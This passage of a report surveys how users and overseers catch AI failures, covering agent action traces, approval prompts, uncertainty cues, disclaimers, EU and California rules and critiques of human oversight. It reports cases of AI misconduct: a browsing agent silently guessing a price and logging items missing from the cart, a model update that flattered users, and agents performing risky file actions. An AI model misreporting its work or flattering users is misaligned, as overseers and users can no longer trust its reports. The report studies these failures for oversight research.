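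A provider can also ignore what users find. Stanford HAI notes that outsiders can audit a system without the company's consent if they obtain suitable data, but must then rely on public pressure to get anything changed. Discussion on the provider's own forum brings users together, as it did at Yelp, but Shen and colleagues warn that the provider could suppress it. Users sometimes reduce the harm themselves. On TikTok, people who believed the recommendation algorithm was hiding videos by Black and LGBTQ+ creators watched and commented on those videos to make them more visible.

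Even when a provider responds, the fault may return. In 2020 Google announced that it had stopped its translation software from assigning stereotyped genders when translating from languages with gender-neutral pronouns. In 2021 users found the same problem in other languages.

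## Which interface designs help people catch failures

Collective audits usually find a fault after it has affected people. An interface can help a single user catch a fault earlier, while the answer or the agent's work is still on the screen. Designers have tried many ways to help at different steps between a failure and its correction.

| Design | What the user sees | Step it should help |
|---|---|---|
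| Action trace | The agent's steps, often with summaries and screenshots | Noticing a fault and finding its cause |
| Plan preview | What the agent intends to do | Correcting a misunderstanding before work starts |
| Approval prompt | One action, before it happens | Stopping a harmful action |
| Evidence from the system | The data, calculation or web page behind a claim | Noticing that the claim is wrong |
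| Uncertainty wording | Which answers, or parts of them, are doubtful | Deciding what to check |
| Source links | Where the information is supposed to come from | Checking it |
| Forced reflection | A delay or a question before the answer | Forming an independent judgement |
| Refusal | That the system has no answer | Recognising the system's limits |

### Reading an agent's steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors using an action trace, the record of an agent's steps. The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface that shows a web-browsing agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, who all worked at a large technology firm and had some experience of agents, so they were better prepared than most lay users.

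In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs at once. One was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none reached the right answer. Another participant ordered a pizza through the agent and believed the log, which listed three items added to the cart, although the cart in the browser contained only two.

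Participants found the trace long, repetitive, and hard to return to after doing something else. Those who noticed a problem didn't always act on it. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

The second study tested three shorter summaries, which the researchers made by hand. A flowchart showed the main steps. A "citation" summary explained the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. A "specification" listed the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that the family would bring no guests. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly in 39% of cases with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. But each summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain part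 of the difference. The specification took the longest to review.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. This is a weak reason for trust, because a sound process can still contain a wrong number. In the aquarium task, for example, the right method is to look up the prices, multiply by four visits and subtract the cost of the passes, but the answer can still be wrong if one of the prices is a guess.

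For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that combined requirements and assumptions with links to the full trace, the screenshots and the websites. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the ordinary trace for four and the new display for the other four. The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages and averages.

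| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers doubted | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which the researchers don't consider a meaningful gain. The difference came entirely from two fewer false alarms. Participants missed as many errors as before, but they caught errors about 15% faster.

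More worryingly, the new display removed a clue to which answers needed rechecking. With the ordinary trace, participants were less confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the right ones, but this difference disappeared with the new display. Twelve people are too few to be certain of either effect. The confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the increase in misplaced confidence only just excludes it.

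The ticks may have contributed to this false assurance. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick. The experiment may underestimate how much a better display can help, because participants could use the web freely and many did the task themselves. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

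The list of assumptions seems the most useful part for lay users. In the first study, only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay different prices. A parent who reads "assumes you are not a Washington resident" can correct that assumption without knowing anything about agents.

### Plans and permission to act

A plan preview lets the user correct a misunderstanding before the agent starts. People seem to pay some attention to plans. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but 3% of its requests to carry out a single action, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). However, a rejection may only mean that the user has changed their mind, and Anthropic doesn't say how many faulty plans users approve. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research by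 He and colleagues in which involving users in planning did not help them trust the agent appropriately.

A preview also can't show decisions that arise later. The step "Find the youth price" looks fine in a plan, and the problem appears only when the agent can't find one.

Approval prompts appear just before the system acts. Claude Code's users approve 97% of them. Most of the actions are probably safe, so even someone who read every prompt closely would approve most of them. To measure attention more directly, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for what the testers believed was an ordinary coding study. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or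 more prompts.

The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than people working on real projects. Anthropic also published the figures to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automatic check. The study doesn't report a false-alarm rate, but the 3% of prompts that ordinary users reject can serve as a rough substitute. Combined with the 13.6% hit rate, it gives a d′ of about 0.8, which means the testers could tell dangerous commands from routine ones to some extent but rejected a command only when they were very suspicious.

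Many prompts also give users too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the user's review of actions played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had allowed every action in advance, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever instructions the file contains. A gym manager could decide much better if the prompt showed that the agent was about to delete last year's membership records and could not restore them.

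More technical users want something similar. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which drew on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that they cared whether an action matched their request, whether they could undo it and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. Even a well-worded approval prompt can miss a danger that builds up over several steps. Reading a customer list and sending an email may each be acceptable, but together they can leak the list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined consequences.

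Users can reduce prompts by setting standing rules, but these may allow more than people realise. As of June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain commands. Nearly all of them had allowed either every command or a general programming tool such as Python, and Anthropic considers the two practically equivalent. A lay user would have little reason to suspect that permission to run Python covers almost anything a computer can do.

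### Evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's word

The participant who ordered the pizza could have found the mistake by looking at the cart instead of the agent's log. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a general version of this idea. Its chatbot analyses data and attaches a link to each claim. The link opens a small window with the steps and results of the analysis behind that claim.

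In one crowdsourced experiment, participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with these links than with no explanation. In another, participants rated incorrect claims as less accurate with the links than with no explanation or with the program code. Ratings moved in the right direction for both kinds of claim, which is better than a general increase in trust or suspicion. For correct claims, the links showed no clear advantage over code. The paper suggests that they worked better than code for incorrect claims because people find the steps easier to follow, which would matter even more to lay users. The experiments measured how accurate the claims seemed, not whether people acted on them.

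For the gym's billing program, similar evidence might be one member's bill with every charge and refund listed beside the total. The manager could then see that the total didn't include the refund.

Evidence can still mislead when the system chooses which parts to show. Some of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants accepted wrong answers because they could see supporting screenshots, and one complained that an agent's citations make people follow the path the agent took. For example, a screenshot of an outdated price supports the wrong answer and doesn't show that the agent missed a newer page. Experts may be misled too. *VArify* (2026), which describes a tool for checking answers about food science, cites a study in which experts in knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) trusted incorrect answers too much when helpful-looking diagrams accompanied them.

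### Uncertainty, links and explanations in a chat

A chatbot can tell the user that it may be wrong. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on incorrect answers, though the effect depended on the wording. Such phrases should also leave people willing to accept correct answers, which is harder to achieve.

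*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment with 400 people that compared three designs on two tasks, answering logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimating numbers from images. One design kept a disclaimer on the screen, another highlighted words for which the model's uncertainty was high, and the third gave advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each design reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some versions of the tasks. But the designs generally didn't make people better at accepting right advice while rejecting wrong advice, and in some conditions people became more confident after a poor decision.

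A disclaimer appears beside both right and wrong answers, so it can make users more suspicious in general but not better at telling the two apart. The billing tests that could not reveal the missing refunds have the same weakness.

Highlighting can work better, but only if the model is less certain when it is wrong. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), which compared uncertainty shown at several levels of detail, some participants complained that the AI's stated certainty did not always match the quality of its answers, and they became less willing to use it as a guide. Many participants checked answers even when they saw no uncertainty information, because AI had given them wrong answers before. Broken or irrelevant links also alerted some participants, and lay users can recognise these signs without knowing the subject.

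In the experiment with the fictional chatbot Theta, working links to sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. But *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that participants opened at least one link only 22–28% of the time, and that the researchers had made sure the links led to reliable pages with correct information. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from seeing a reputable name beside the answer.

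That benefit may not carry over to a deployed chatbot, where nobody has vetted the links. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that chatbots can misrepresent a source or cite one that doesn't exist.

People rarely hover over or click the references in commercial chatbots either. In a user study for *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants did so less than 25% of the time on every platform. Rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction stayed high even for systems with less accurate references. Since people hovered more often than they clicked, a hover preview of the relevant sentence might reach more of them than a link alone.

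Checking doesn't always correct a wrong belief. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but overreliance persisted. Some checked the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. Others treated one agreeing source as enough, and the first answer they saw influenced how they judged what they found later. Participants also agreed more often with a chatbot with a warm manner, specifically when it was wrong.

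Explanations are the least promising of these additions, because in the Theta experiment they also made wrong answers more persuasive unless readers spotted a contradiction. An interface could mark contradictions for readers, or generate several answers and mark where they differ. This would save readers some work, but it would not help with a wrong date that the chatbot repeats consistently, and the lack of a mark might make that date seem more reliable.

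### Making people think before they accept an answer

Since the first answer people see influences their later judgement, some designs ask for the user's judgement first. Researchers call designs like this cognitive forcing functions. *VArify* lists several kinds: delaying the AI's answer, asking for an initial judgement, and prompting the user to consider risks and alternatives. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* mentions another, in which users have to choose between seeing the AI's suggestion and seeing how confident the AI is.

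Asking users to make their own judgement before they see the program's answer works best when they know the task. The gym manager could write down what one member owes before looking at the program's figure, and a difference would be hard to overlook. The Michigan voter doesn't know the deadline, so has no date to compare with the program's. At most, the interface could ask the voter which office would know the deadline, which might prompt a phone call but wouldn't itself reveal that the date on the screen is wrong.

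*VArify* makes a similar objection. Forcing functions encourage people to reflect but don't show them where the fault is. They also slow down every answer, including the many that are right. The earlier exploratory finding on showing users arguments for both possible answers gives some support for prompting people to consider alternatives. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that forcing functions might reduce the misplaced confidence they observed, but have not tested this.

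### Refusing to answer

When a system refuses to answer, the user can't miss a failure that might otherwise have been silent. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) describes a system built on this principle. Sales staff used it for about two years to ask about sales and stock in shops. Wu led the project at Apple between 2021 and 2024. The staff could not read database queries, so they had no practical way to check a figure.

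The system separates understanding the question from calculating the answer. A language model helps find out what the user wants and phrase the reply. A program without a language model compares the request with a few thousand question templates written by people who know the data. If one fits, the system restates the question in ordinary language and asks the user to confirm it. The program fetches the figure from the database only after the user confirms. If no template fits, the system declines and suggests the nearest questions it can answer.

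Wu calls this structural abstention. The more common approach, statistical abstention, has a model produce an answer and then estimate whether it is reliable enough to show. A structural refusal needs no such estimate, because the program cannot express a question outside its templates.

The benefit is clearest when a reasonable question has no single correct answer. Suppose a manager asks for phone sales in premium and standard shops in one city, and some shops belong to both classes. Premium shops sold 60 phones and standard shops sold 80, but both figures include the same 30 sales from shops in both classes. Adding the two figures gives 140, although the shops sold only 110 phones. A language model that wrote its own query might return either number, and both look plausible. Wu's system instead shows a message that the user has named two classes and prompts them to ask about one at a time.

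Some silent failures remain. A user may confirm the restated question without reading it properly, and a badly written template will produce the same wrong figure every time.

The main drawback of a more cautious system is lower coverage, meaning it answers a smaller share of questions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 85 correctly and 15 wrongly, without marking which is which. A more cautious system that answers 60 correctly and declines 40 prevents 15 wrong figures but leaves 40 questions for a human analyst. On these invented numbers, caution is worthwhile if a wrong figure does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a delay (40 ÷ 15). That may well be true if the figure decides how much stock to order, but not if someone is only curious.

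Wu can't say how the design traded errors against refusals in practice, because the team never recorded how often the system answered, asked for more details or declined, and the paper leaves out accuracy figures. Wu also acknowledges that nobody has tested the paper's central claim by counting how many errors users notice with each kind of system. Wu recommends the design only where users can't inspect the query, the same kinds of question recur, and errors do more harm than refusals. An analyst who reads database queries and asks something new each time would be better off with a system that attempts every question.

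The company eventually began replacing the template system with an agent that could answer more questions. The database still did the arithmetic, but a model now wrote the query, so the system could again return a fluent but wrong answer.

### Showing where the parts join

Designers usually aim for a seamless product, one that hides the joins between its parts. Seamful design, an idea from research on computers in everyday surroundings, deliberately shows some of these joins so that people can allow for their weaknesses. For example, the pale circle around the dot on a phone's map shows how uncertain the position is. If the circle covers two parallel streets, the user knows to look for a street sign.

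An action trace lists everything the agent did, whereas a seamful display would highlight the points where something may have gone wrong between one part of the system and the next. For the Michigan voter, it might show that the date came from a web page last updated in 2024. The label in Claude's app that names a substitute model also marks such a point. Users can tell from it that the quality of the answers may have changed, but not whether a particular answer is wrong.

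The display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested had some of these features. It listed the agent's assumptions and separated requirements the agent had met from those the evidence contradicted and those the evidence could not settle. In the study of the three summaries, one participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other two summaries conveyed unjustified confidence. This is evidence that people understand and value such information. But participants did not catch more errors with the final display, and because it also included links, highlights and ticks, the experiment can't isolate the effect of showing the agent's assumptions and the status of each requirement.

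### What overseers want from an interface

The designs so far assume that users will keep looking for failures. Two studies asked people who had overseen an AI system what they needed to keep doing so, and both studies involved people who knew the subject well.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports a study in which twelve people with experience grading in psychology or computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most began by regrading every test themselves and comparing the results, which they found inefficient and frustrating. They concluded that it made more sense to focus on certain cases, such as unusual answers, tests with no points or full points, and students who might fail because of an AI error.

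Participants then designed their own interfaces on paper. They wanted to understand their role and the AI's strengths and weaknesses, contribute meaningfully, and exchange views with colleagues. Two of the four groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each grade because they would encourage people to regrade everything. One participant wanted to start with the grades in which the AI had the least confidence. This would save time but miss errors the AI made with high confidence, so it would be sensible to also check a few randomly chosen grades. Nobody tested whether the paper designs helped people catch more errors.

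In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and a chatbot for a statistics course, and wrote feedback on how the chatbot had behaved. They called the work boring, tedious and tiring, and most couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect. They also had no shared idea of how the chatbot should behave. One tutor noticed having criticised something in one conversation and its opposite in another.

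In the ninth week the researchers introduced six changes. Tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with each other and send messages to students. They also received comments on their feedback, and the researchers used the feedback once to revise the chatbot's hidden instructions.

Seven of the eight tutors valued being able to choose conversations, and sharing gave them a sense of community. In questionnaires, all but one reported a greater sense of mastering the task. But the tutors still doubted that their work mattered, because their feedback did not regularly lead to visible improvements. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can make up for a system that doesn't visibly change when overseers correct it.

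The study did not count the errors that tutors found, so it can't show whether more satisfying work was also more effective. The filter could even make the work less effective if tutors chose the conversations they found interesting and nobody checked the dull ones for errors. Unlike the tutors, a lay user who corrects a wrong date benefits directly. But a user who clicks a thumbs-down button, like the tutors, will probably never learn whether it changed anything.

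### What another signal costs

Every additional warning takes some attention, and the user also has to decide what it means when an answer has no warning. Take the user who received 200 answers, 20 of them wrong, and caught 8 of the errors without help. Suppose the interface marks 14 of the wrong answers as doubtful, along with 36 of the 180 right ones. Only 28% of the 50 marked answers are wrong, but just 4% of the unmarked answers are, compared with 10% of all answers.

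It would be natural for a user to check the marked answers and accept the rest. The user would then miss the 6 unmarked errors and would have to recognise more than 8 of the 14 marked ones to do better than without the marks. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants recognised 54% of wrong answers after checking each one for about four minutes. At that rate, the user would catch between 7 and 8 errors, slightly fewer than without the marks, and spend more than three hours on the 50 checks.

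The share of marks that are justified falls as the system improves. If the 20 wrong answers were among 2,000 answers and the marks were just as accurate, the user would see 410 marks, of which about one in 29 would be justified.

Designers can reduce the burden on people by interrupting them only for important actions and keeping the rest in a record they can open. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends something similar. But the software then has to identify the important actions before anyone knows which ones have gone wrong. In the aquarium task, an estimated ticket price was enough to make the answer wrong, though it would hardly seem important enough to justify an interruption.

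## What providers tell users, and what the law requires

Providers can also give users information about the system, such as general warnings, notices about model changes and test reports. These disclosures don't require software to judge each answer or action.

### On the screen and elsewhere

The best-known disclosure is probably the line in ChatGPT's window that reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The wording is the same whether a user asks for a poem or a registration deadline. Many other disclosures appear outside the conversation.

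| Information | Where the user finds it |
|---|---|
| The system can make mistakes | Beside the conversation |
| Which model the user has selected | In the app's menu, sometimes only as a product name that covers several models |
| A different model has answered | In Claude's app, in the conversation; in ChatGPT in September 2025, only by asking |
| The provider has changed or retired a model | In release notes on a help page |
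| The service is down or working badly | On a separate status page |
| What caused an earlier fault | In a report on the company's website, often weeks later |
| How the model did in safety tests | In a system card, a technical report that can run to more than a hundred pages |

A voter who gets a strange answer would have to know that a status page exists, open it and find a notice that matches the problem. Bugs made Claude's answers worse in 2025, and Anthropic posted the notice about them on its status page five weeks after the first bug.

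Release notes are easier to read than system cards. In its notes for 10 February 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.2 Instant and told users to expect answers that are "more measured and grounded in tone". This is better than in April 2025, when OpenAI didn't proactively announce the update that led GPT-4o to flatter users. But the 2026 note describes an effect OpenAI intended, and a similar note in 2025 might not have warned users about the flattery, which was unintended.

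In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that could send sensitive or emotional messages to another model. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system decided whether to switch models for each message and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". The Decoder reported that users got no notice of a switch, so they had to suspect one before they could ask. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes a user who called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater".

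OpenAI had a good reason for the switch itself. OpenAI (2025) says that the router looks for signs of acute distress and that mental health experts guided the changes. Telling users that the software had detected distress might well have upset them. A neutral label naming the model, like the one in Claude's app, would avoid this.

Warnings about particular subjects have become rarer. According to AuntMinnie's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*, 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions carried a medical disclaimer in 2022, but only 0.97% did in 2025. In *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory criticises Google for playing down warnings about the medical advice in the summaries above its search results. A reminder that a chatbot isn't a doctor appears where a mistake could do serious harm, though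 it doesn't show which advice is wrong.

### Whether general warnings change what people do

Most people already know that generative AI can make mistakes, which is the content of the general warning. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of these, 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and 2% said it never does. Among the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked its output at least sometimes.

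That last figure may overstate how much people check. The question came after others about AI's mistakes, which could have encouraged respondents to present themselves as careful. Only 25% mentioned comparing the output with another source, and 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, but a wrong registration deadline usually does neither. When researchers recorded people using commercial chatbots, participants rarely hovered over or clicked the references.

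Experiments with ChatGPT's own disclaimer have found no clear effect. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that divided 603 US adults into six groups. Several groups read a misleading ChatGPT-written article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich eventually benefit everyone. Participants who then saw ChatGPT's disclaimer relied on the article's claims about as much as those who didn't. A 174-word passage explaining why AI gets things wrong lowered participants' trust in AI-generated information in general, but did not significantly change how much they relied on this article.

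In a second experiment with 620 people, a correction did reduce the article's influence. The correction included criticisms of the theory and a statement that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading. But a provider can attach such a correction only if it already knows the answer is wrong.

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested the same disclaimer on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then read advice attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other diagnosis. They changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. Lay users might react differently, since these students mostly rejected the advice even without the warning, which left it little room to reduce reliance. The study also can't rule out a sizeable effect, because its confidence interval includes both a halving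 and a doubling of the odds of a changed diagnosis.

Inattention to small print can't fully explain why warnings fail. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 669 people worked with AI-written paragraphs about their political opinions. Those who got a warning had to acknowledge it in a pop-up before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between versions. Some warnings were specific, for instance that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. None reliably changed how often people edited the text (23.1% without a warning) or preferred it to their own (57.8%). The paper suggests that people may knowingly accept some distortion in return for clearer writing.

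Telling people to be suspicious doesn't reliably help. In four experiments for *Interacting with fallible AI*, researchers told some participants to stay sceptical and check every piece of advice. The instruction improved performance, measured by d′, in one experiment, but in the others it made no difference or seemed to make performance slightly worse. *But it sounded confident* found that the effect of disclaimers on people's willingness to seek a second opinion about medical advice varied by scenario.

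The best evidence for a general warning comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), the 400-person experiment that compared a disclaimer with highlighted words and implied answers. The disclaimer reminded people to verify the advice and adapt it to their own problem. On two questions from the law-school admission test, it significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice, but it didn't significantly raise the share of correct final answers. When people estimated the number of beans in a jar, the disclaimer didn't significantly improve that balance.

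Participants also answered each question before they saw the advice, so unlike the Michigan voter, they had their own answer to compare with it. Bo and colleagues caution that people who see the same disclaimer every day may learn to ignore it.

These experiments don't show how many people normally read or remember the warning. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 mostly well-educated people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much a disclaimer had influenced their opinion of a short text. The average rating was 3.12 for texts without a disclaimer and between 3.23 and 3.40 for texts with one, depending on its position. People apparently can't judge this influence well, so their ratings are poor evidence of whether they noticed the warning.

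Respondents to Kelley and colleagues' survey disliked reminders that AI makes mistakes and preferred advice to double-check results. Some wanted to know how to check, how often AI is wrong and on which subjects it is more reliable. Kelley and colleagues recommend that providers avoid vague, repeated warnings. Three of the five work for Google, which has an interest in that conclusion. The survey also measured only which phrases people liked, not whether the phrases helped them catch errors. Respondents also liked hearing that AI is "constantly improving", a message that could make them check less.

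Some independent evidence supports giving people more specific information. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites research that found descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task. A chatbot could give such a description by warning users that it often gets local election deadlines wrong, if its provider had measured this.

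### What the EU's AI Act requires, and for whom

Much of the information that the EU's AI Act requires goes to organisations and authorities. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or offers it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system for its work. An employer that buys software to screen applicants is a deployer. The Act classes such software as high-risk, along with many systems that help decide who gets public benefits or a loan.

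| Article | Who must act | Who benefits | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployers | Instructions that cover accuracy, limitations, known risks and oversight |
| 14 | Provider of a high-risk system | People who oversee it | A design that lets them detect faults, stay aware of automation bias, override results and stop the system |
| 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Employees and people the system helps decide about | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support; notice that the system is in use |
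| 50 | Provider of a system that interacts with people | Its users | Notice that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |
| 53 | Provider of a general-purpose model | Authorities, on request | Technical documentation, including known or estimated energy consumption |
| 86 | Deployer of certain high-risk systems | People significantly affected by a decision | On request, an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

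According to the law firm Cobalt, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and kept 2 August as the start date for the transparency duties in Article 50. It delayed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU safety rules. Providers of older systems also get more time to mark the content their systems generate, but not to tell people that they are dealing with AI, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

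The right to an explanation in Article 86 was not postponed, but it depends on the rules that define a high-risk system, so it probably can't have much effect before those rules apply. The Omnibus also relaxed the duty to teach staff about AI. According to the law firm Abreu Advogados, organisations must still promote such knowledge but no longer have to ensure a specific level.

Little of this reaches an ordinary consumer. Suppose a voter in Lyon asks ChatGPT about the deadline for a French election. A general assistant is not normally a high-risk system, so Articles 13, 14 and 26 don't apply. The energy documentation goes to the authorities. Article 50 entitles the voter to know that ChatGPT is an AI system, which is obvious to most users. The article doesn't require the provider to warn about errors, name the model that answered or announce a change of model.

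A gym manager in Lyon who uses an AI agent for billing would count as a deployer under the EU AI Act. But a billing program isn't normally high-risk, so the manager would have no right under Article 13 to instructions on how accurate the agent is.

Once the high-risk rules apply, an employer that uses screening software will have to tell job applicants so, and a rejected applicant will be able to ask what part the software played. But an explanation of one rejection can't reveal a gap between groups, which takes hundreds of cases to detect. The employer may have that many cases, and the provider's instructions must, where appropriate, describe how the system performs for particular groups.

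### Reminders under California law

American states are also regulating chatbots. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills in state legislatures this year, 16 of which became law. California already had a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, and requires a clear notice that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might think it is.

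This resembles Article 50, but the Californian law also requires that, if the operator knows the user is a minor, the chatbot repeat the notice and suggest a break at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. People injured by a violation can sue for damages. Neither law requires the notice to state how often the chatbot is wrong.

Repeating the notice may harm some of the people it is meant to protect, even if they read and understand it. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, told Kokal (2026) that reminders that a chatbot is artificial could worsen feelings of isolation or depression.

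### Green's case against oversight rules

Articles 14 and 26 are based on the assumption that a suitable person can catch a system's errors. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, challenges this assumption in rules for public agencies. He argues that people are unable to provide the oversight these rules demand, so the rules make faulty algorithms seem safe enough to use and let agencies and vendors escape responsibility for the harm. Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it.

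This can happen even if overseers catch some errors. Suppose an agency will use a program to decide on benefits only if it wrongly rejects less than 5% of eligible people. The program alone wrongly rejects 8%. The agency expects its staff to catch half of these errors, which would leave 4%, so it adopts the program. If the staff catch only one error in five, 6.4% remain. Out of 10,000 eligible people, 640 are wrongly denied benefits instead of the expected 400. The staff have helped 160 people, but the agency would not have adopted the program if it had known how many errors they would miss.

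Much of the evidence supports Green's claim about people's abilities. Participants in the hiring experiment largely adopted the AI's bias, and few testers in Anthropic's study rejected a dangerous command. But saying that people can't oversee AI at all would be too strong. In the coding experiment, advanced programmers resolved over half of the silent defects, and participants as a group did better after seeing their earlier results.

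His claim that oversight rules legitimise faulty algorithms is harder to test because it depends on what agencies would have done without the rules, and experiments on individual users can't show that. Most companies in the 2024 hiring survey kept a person involved, but they might have used the software even without one.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* offers one reply to Green, arguing that oversight can work if organisations train overseers and give them the means to act. Article 26 takes a similar approach. It doesn't mention time, although "support" could include it. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as observing that overseers work to tight schedules and have many cases to review. People who checked an AI system's grading had less than 15 seconds per answer, which would leave even an expert little chance to catch errors.

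An organisation could test its overseers by adding known errors to their cases, then counting how many they catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly flag. Some teams with enough time and training might do well. Green's proposal would require evidence that overseers are effective before an organisation could use the algorithm, whereas the Act mainly requires organisations to appoint suitable people.

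### Who is responsible for checking

Providers that tell chatbot users to check important information are asking them to do an overseer's job. Unlike overseers in a workplace, these users have no employer who can give them more time or better training.

Companies can't always avoid responsibility for what their chatbots tell users. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which the airline's chatbot gave misleading information. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was available elsewhere on its website.

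Courts have been stricter with lawyers who filed documents containing citations invented by AI, treating the errors as the lawyers' professional failure to check rather than excusable mistakes by a tool. The stricter treatment makes sense because a lawyer can look up each cited case and has a duty to do so, while an airline's customer has little reason to check one part of the company's website against another.

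Advertising can also undermine a warning that an AI system may make mistakes. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, with a $193,000 penalty, for claiming without evidence that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer. Someone who believes such a claim has little reason to take such a warning seriously.

A disclosure gives users some power if they see it before they act and can respond to it. The label in Claude's app that names a substitute model meets both conditions. ChatGPT's general warning appears in time, but users still have to work out what needs checking and where.

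A link to the state's election office beside every answer about deadlines would be more useful to the Michigan voter. The provider could add it without knowing whether the date was wrong. Many voters would not click the link, but those who did would have a better source than the chatbot.
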